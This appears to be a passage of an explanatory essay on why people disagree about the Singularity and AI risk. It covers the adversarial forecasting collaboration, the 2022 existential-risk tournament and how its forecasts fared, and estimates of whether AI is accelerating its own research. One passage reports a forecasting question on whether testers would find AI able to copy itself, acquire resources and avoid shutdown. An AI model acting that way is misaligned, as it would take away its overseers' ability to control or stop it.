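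At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing every human is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. Concerned participants gave much the same list when stating the sceptics' case, and the sceptics described the concerned side's arguments about as well. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, though they allowed that there might be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

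Someone who blames disbelief on a lack of imagination could point out that a sceptic can summarise an argument for catastrophe without vividly picturing one, just as a student can recite the causes of a war without imagining the trenches. However, one concerned participant, restating the sceptics' view, wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. On this account, the sceptics deliberately kept vivid stories from affecting their forecasts, which was a reasonable precaution given what happened to Carroll's students.

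One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, made the reverse accusation. Blake thought the concerned group's estimates were too high because they had "a far easier time envisioning" catastrophic futures than harmless ones. This explanation also uses the availability heuristic, but to explain belief rather than disbelief. Blake was observing opponents, as the Extropians were when they diagnosed the public, and did not measure what either side could imagine.

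### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for events that might bring the two sides closer by 2030. One of the best questions they considered was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

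Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the answer would change the estimates of Blake, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% but Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If testers did not find them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is therefore roughly 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, so even one of the most useful questions would reduce the disagreement by only about 5% on average. If the tests did not find the abilities, the reduction would be about 15%.

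If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic would raise the estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. That is a large change of mind, though it looks small in percentage points and would barely narrow the gap with someone at 25%. Concerned participants put much more trust in theory than sceptics did. If most careful experts agreed on a theoretical way to make advanced AI safe, the concerned participants' median estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change.

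The report traces much of this to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Both starting points come from the past. A sceptic may have imagined a sudden catastrophe clearly and then asked how often anything like it had happened.

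The project was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already kept to low estimates throughout one forecasting tournament, so they probably didn't include people who change their minds easily. The question was also about catastrophe, and a person can think a catastrophe unlikely while expecting superintelligence to arrive and behave well. The results show that some people remain doubtful after studying the arguments closely, but not how many members of the public would still doubt the Singularity after 80 hours of study.

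Conceptual flexibility may still have played a part. Some early readers of the report guessed that concerned participants would score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes interest in new ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute had noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which suggested they were more conscientious. It proposed studying both personality traits. A link between openness and belief would support part of the Extropians' diagnosis, but it would not show that open people make better forecasts, since they may also be quicker to accept bad ideas.

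### A dispute about history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws on the writings of prominent forecasters and critics to argue that people disagree about AI because they assume different things about how the world changes. If so, learning more about AI may not bring them together. The paper considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks, will transform society, but not whether that would be good or bad.

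They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and divide them by how certain they are. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he treats the outcome as inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he treats it as likely. Weak sceptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect less growth, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are meaningless, or at least much less useful than short-term ones.

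Fisher and Severini then identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, if only by assumption:

- Can something that is not biological be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, hold steady or stall?

The first question matters to philosophers such as John Searle, who argued that a mind depends on biology. Both groups of forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected machines to surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work, so this question did not divide them.

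Believers in the Singularity easily mistake distrust of long-range forecasts for a lack of imagination. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. Kurzweil, by contrast, extended his curve of progress back to the beginning of the universe and forward to the Singularity. Acemoglu may be able to picture a transformed world in 2060, but he thinks nobody has the evidence to say whether it will arrive.

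For the third question, Fisher and Severini compare how fast innovations appear with how fast new bottlenecks slow them down. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and the world heads towards a singularity. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. At that rate, a country would need about fourteen times (2 to the power of 50/13) as much research effort after fifty years to keep progress steady. Someone thinking of this research will react to a forecast of runaway growth very differently from someone thinking of computer chips.

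Both people who expect progress to keep accelerating and people who expect it to level off have been too confident in their predictions. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, argued that growth in a competitive world follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population. By 2025 about 92% of Americans were online. Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagreed only about when the curves would flatten. If so, difficulty imagining the other's future does not explain their disagreement.

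The argument helps to explain why well-informed people can continue to disagree so widely, but Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Economists can measure research productivity, as Bloom and his colleagues did, and further measurements could make one of the three paths look more likely. Good's intelligence explosion also does not require exponential progress in technology as a whole, though Fisher and Severini say that anyone who expects AGI soon must defend such progress.

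### Why officials began to listen

Most people have never studied the arguments or the growth curves. According to research cited by Fisher and Severini, people without technical training generally know little about how AI works and rely on metaphors and the opinions of prominent figures. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that public discussion often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at large technology companies were seriously trying to build it.

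By then some officials had already changed how they spoke about AI. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, warned in a statement that AI might cause human extinction, an idea that in 2001 had circulated mainly among transhumanists on email lists. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, who had left Google that month because of his fears about AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the world must take such warnings seriously.

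Greater conceptual flexibility is a poor explanation for the change, because officials are unlikely to have become more flexible thinkers in two weeks. They may have been flexible enough all along but had no reason to think flexibly about this subject. Trusted advocates are a better explanation. Guterres said the alarm was loudest "from the developers who designed it", which suggests he was relying on their authority. But GPT-4, which powered the most capable version of ChatGPT at the time, had come out that spring, and anyone could see what it did. GPT-4 and the advocates' warnings came at about the same time, so the timing alone can't show which persuaded people.

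The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration give some reason to think both matter. Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. Both groups also expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence, though conformity could have the same effect.

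Official attention does not show that officials believe in superintelligence. One sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. A minister who agreed could support strict regulation while thinking that disaster would almost certainly never come. Polls that ask only whether people want governments to control AI have the same problem. To find out what people believe, pollsters have to ask how likely they think superintelligence is, and by when.

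A randomised experiment could separate the possible causes. Researchers would first ask people how likely superintelligence is by 2050, have them describe a world with it, and measure their openness to experience. They would then vary three things independently. Half the participants would imagine a day in a world with superintelligence, and the other half would imagine a day in a world where AI had stopped improving. Half would watch a current AI system solve a hard problem, and the rest would watch an unrelated film. Everyone would read the same case for superintelligence, but only half would learn that eminent scientists supported it.

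All participants would then give their estimates again, immediately and a month later. With about 800 people, the researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation from any one of the three treatments. If a lack of imagination causes disbelief, people whose first descriptions were vaguest should also have given the lowest estimates, and the imagining exercise should raise their estimates most. If authority or visible evidence matters more, the scientists' names or the demonstration should have the larger effect. The researchers should also ask how hard people found the imagining exercise, because the disease experiment by Sherman and colleagues suggests that people who try to picture superintelligence and fail may come to doubt it more.

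## Whose expectations have fared better since 2001?

In October 2001, Yudkowsky put 90% of the probability of a Singularity between 2005 and 2020, and extended the period to 2025 if nobody organised an effort to bring it about. Both dates have passed. AI improved greatly in those years, but no machine began the runaway self-improvement he expected.

He wrote that only something like a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, could delay the Singularity until 2050. He said regulation, inequality and "strangulation of capital markets" would not be enough. Neither the war nor the revolt happened, so the forecast failed by the conditions he had set.

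A forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss proves little, but it is still evidence. Yudkowsky gave at most a 10% chance of reaching the end of 2025 without a Singularity. A sceptic who gave the Singularity a 1% chance by then gave that outcome 99%, so the odds favouring the sceptic's view over Yudkowsky's rise about tenfold. But Spike Jones, who expected to wait about fifty years, would also have thought a Singularity by 2025 unlikely, so his view gains nearly as much. The miss therefore counts heavily against early dates but hardly separates people who expected the Singularity later from people who never expected it.

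### Dates that have passed and dates that have not

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expectation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Expired |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | The Singularity by 2006 at the latest | Expired |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 90% between 2005 and 2020, or 2025 without an organised drive | Expired |
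| Kurzweil | By 2002 | Superhuman AI in 2029, the Singularity from 2040 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Jones | 2001 | The Singularity in about fifty years | Open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI probably not before 2040, but more likely than not by 2100 | Open |

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave exact years for his prediction because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A prediction of success "within thirty years" never reaches its deadline if somebody renews it every year, but Vinge's deadline is fixed and about four years away.

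Vinge had also named signs to look for in the meantime. One was that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s if no Singularity was coming, which did not happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some of that growth comes from companies buying more chips rather than better ones, but it is still far from the leveling off he described.

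Vinge expected that if the Singularity was coming, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would finally come true. These signs are harder to find. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Vinge did better with his prediction that radical ideas would quickly become commonplace, as officials' response to the 2023 extinction warning suggests.

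Kurzweil's dates come from Yudkowsky's account of a discussion between Kurzweil and Vinge. Kurzweil's 2005 book gave 2045 for the Singularity itself. None of these dates has arrived, so events have not yet proved him right or wrong. Yudkowsky had accused Kurzweil of failing to grasp how much fast machine minds would change the pace of research, but Kurzweil's slower timetable has lasted longer.

The sceptics of that period are harder to grade because they seldom gave dates. McCarthy's estimate of five to five hundred years can't be proved wrong until the twenty-sixth century. Aaronson's guess that human-level AI was many centuries away could be proved wrong much sooner, but no test that both sides accept has done so yet. Szabo's claim that specialised machines would beat general ones has fared worse, because one chatbot can now write a recipe, a poem and a working computer program. The best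 record of numerical forecasts by sceptics begins in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, answered dozens of shorter-term forecasting questions, and could earn money by persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the median forecasts were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

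The two groups disagreed most about AI, but the superforecasters did not dismiss the risk. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war and 38 times their figure for engineered pathogens.

Few people changed their minds. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, calls it puzzling that rational forecasters with a financial reason to persuade each other did not converge after months of debate and millions of words. Several participants offered mundane explanations in the comments on the announcement. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous users. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another suspected that dividing people into teams had made them stubborn.

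These complaints are believable, but the format can't be the main reason. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration had video calls and much more time for each question, and they did not converge either.

The estimates may also be unreliable. One commenter pointed to a finding that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they had more practice or firmer opinions, but nobody had checked. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, admitted in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

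Like the collaboration, the tournament is an imperfect test of belief in the Singularity, because its main questions were about disaster. The sample of experts was also skewed, since 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been those most interested in unusual risks.

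### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned standard tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

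| Result | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results were not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but that would require the results to be independent. Even the experts did not do well, since they thought each result less likely than not.

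The forecasters seem to have misjudged which technologies would take off, as they also expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster thought that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 600,000, but the real figure was 10,000. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain this mistake, because people who always projected change in a straight line would not have made it.

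Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster failed to beat either the rule of always predicting no change or the rule of extending the current trend. Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened. A sceptic who always predicts no change will therefore have a good record but will miss changes such as the Olympiad medal.

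The people with the best short-term records didn't agree about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

Accuracy may still matter for long-range judgement. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the participants' scores were close together, which makes any correlation hard to detect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster. But he was relying on only three or four people, and admitted he might have noticed them because he shared their opinion.

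Someone who gave the Olympiad medal a 2% chance clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but could still be right about the consequences, including that human extinction is unlikely. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

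### Still too slow in 2026

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the institute asked participants about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

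A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three, so he thought AI as a whole had advanced less than the individual scores suggested. It is fair to warn against reading too much into one small test, but the experts were forecasting the best single model, and one model reached in a few months what they had expected to take five years.

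The panel did better on a question about time horizons. METR defines an AI's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks the AI can complete with a given reliability. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this was within the range of the panel's forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

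At a three-hour horizon, the model still fails one task in five, and the tests cover software tasks, not jobs, so the result does not show that it can replace a programmer for three hours. METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. At the easier standard of 50% reliability, Mythos reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

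Forecasters have responded to such results. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute twice asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed. The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical of the two specialist groups, moved about twice as far as the experts. Reasonable doubters should revise their views this way when the evidence goes against them, though most individuals stayed within a point of their first answer.

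### How soon people now expect general AI

Forecasts for general AI still differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that general AI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
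| Experts, August 2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) | The growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | An AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |

The panel's strict definition of general AI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year of 2050 also assumes that general AI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. Someone with these views takes general AI seriously but is very far from Yudkowsky's estimate of 90% by 2025.

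The rows for August 2025 come from METR's (2025) pilot survey of only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a threefold jump in its growth rate would look something like the start of Good's feedback loop. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees unpublished work that the others don't, but he also has a financial interest in people believing that his company's products will soon be extraordinary.

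His optimism is typical of his position. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Even so, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Many people therefore expect general AI much sooner or much later than the median of 2050.

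### Whether AI has begun to speed itself up

None of these forecasts shows whether an intelligence explosion has begun. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out by looking for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even without growth in human researchers or computing power. This is a weaker condition than a literal singularity.

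In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

The first factor compares the growth of results with the growth of effort. Estimates suggest that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them both roughly tripled each year, so this factor is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale the third factor is about 6.5, so a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

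Cunningham and colleagues had little direct evidence on that, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold increase. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

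The conclusion is less secure than the two percentages make it look. One estimate they list puts the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling would give only about 4% a point, below either threshold. So acceleration was probably not sustaining itself, unless both the fastest estimate of progress and something close to the engineers' own account are right.

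The laboratories' other measures also show AI doing more of the work. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers, and judged that Mythos made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But lines of code don't measure discoveries, and a large increase in the computing devoted to a tool shows what a company expects from it better than what it has achieved. These companies also chose what to measure and publish.

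Independent evidence could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They suspect that AI may first accelerate at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere remains slow. In that case AI could improve its own benchmark scores very quickly without transforming the world as Vinge expected.

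Cunningham and colleagues are cautious for reasons similar to Thorstad's: the easiest improvements run out, and shortages of computing power or data can hold up everything else. They also think political and social barriers could stop the acceleration altogether, whereas in 2001 Yudkowsky ruled out ordinary regulation and a shortage of capital as causes of a long delay. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

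### What the enthusiasts did not foresee

Believers have also argued about which of the three senses of "Singularity" best fits what happened. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a post written for a forum with many believers, favors accelerating change and the prediction horizon. It considers Good's intelligence explosion mostly wrong, because AI advanced through years of growing investment and computing power, not through one machine rapidly redesigning itself. Larger models did suddenly gain particular abilities, but each jump opened up only one kind of task. The post accepts that doubting any Singularity was fairly reasonable in the 2000s, but argues that a slow one has already begun.

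The case for accelerating change is the strongest of these, since AI has improved quickly along fairly steady trends. The case for the prediction horizon is much weaker because it rests on the old comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and nothing since 2001 has tested whether people can understand a superhuman mind.

The post also argues from physics that a fast intelligence explosion is impossible. Any ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase information, so a machine would have to obtain far more power before it could become far more intelligent. One commenter answered that such limits are so distant that we can learn almost nothing from them about what AI can do, and asked whether an explosion that took a week instead of a day should count as an "intelligence gust of warm wind". Another noted that a machine might find a better design and get more from the same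 computing power. A third thought it was too early to judge any school right, because no Singularity had happened. That objection is hard to answer if "Singularity" means greater-than-human intelligence. Calling rapid progress a "slow rolling singularity" weakens the original prediction so that it can be counted as true.

Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, noticed a different failure in April 2023. Novelists had written for decades about superintelligent machines, but as far as he knew, none had realised that a world of machines that were, say, "0.01% intelligent" would almost surely come first, with millions of people using them at practically no cost. Knuth (2023) made the remark in a letter about 20 questions he had asked a student to try on ChatGPT. The answers were better written than most people's prose, but they confidently described a novel's chapters and got almost all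 of them wrong, and they failed to account for stock markets being closed on Saturdays.

Knuth was talking about novelists, and he had not searched all of science fiction, but his charge also fits much of the debate on the mailing lists. Their members, who accused the public of lacking imagination, argued at length about planet-sized minds. They said far less about the kind of AI the public would meet first, a fluent, cheap and unreliable program that students would use for homework.

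This stage began to change Knuth's own mind. In 2023 he had called the subject "emphatically not for me". Three years later he was stuck on a problem about a network of m³ points with three arrows leading out of each. He wanted to divide the arrows into three closed tours, each passing through every point exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method for odd values of m on its 31st attempt, after about an hour. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about such systems one of these days.

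Claude had solved a problem that Knuth had been unable to solve for weeks, but it still needed help. Stappers had to restart it after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress, and Knuth supplied the proof that the method always works. When Stappers asked Claude to continue with even values of m, it eventually became unable to run its own programs properly, and other people finished that part with the help of newer models from OpenAI. Few stories about the Singularity had included a machine with such uneven abilities.

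Vinge came closer than most. His 1993 essay recommended building teams of people and computers for chess, art and mathematical problems, and complained that people underestimated the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought such progress was already under way, though its developers mostly didn't recognise it. But when he imagined the arrival of superhuman AI, he pictured startled researchers protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!"
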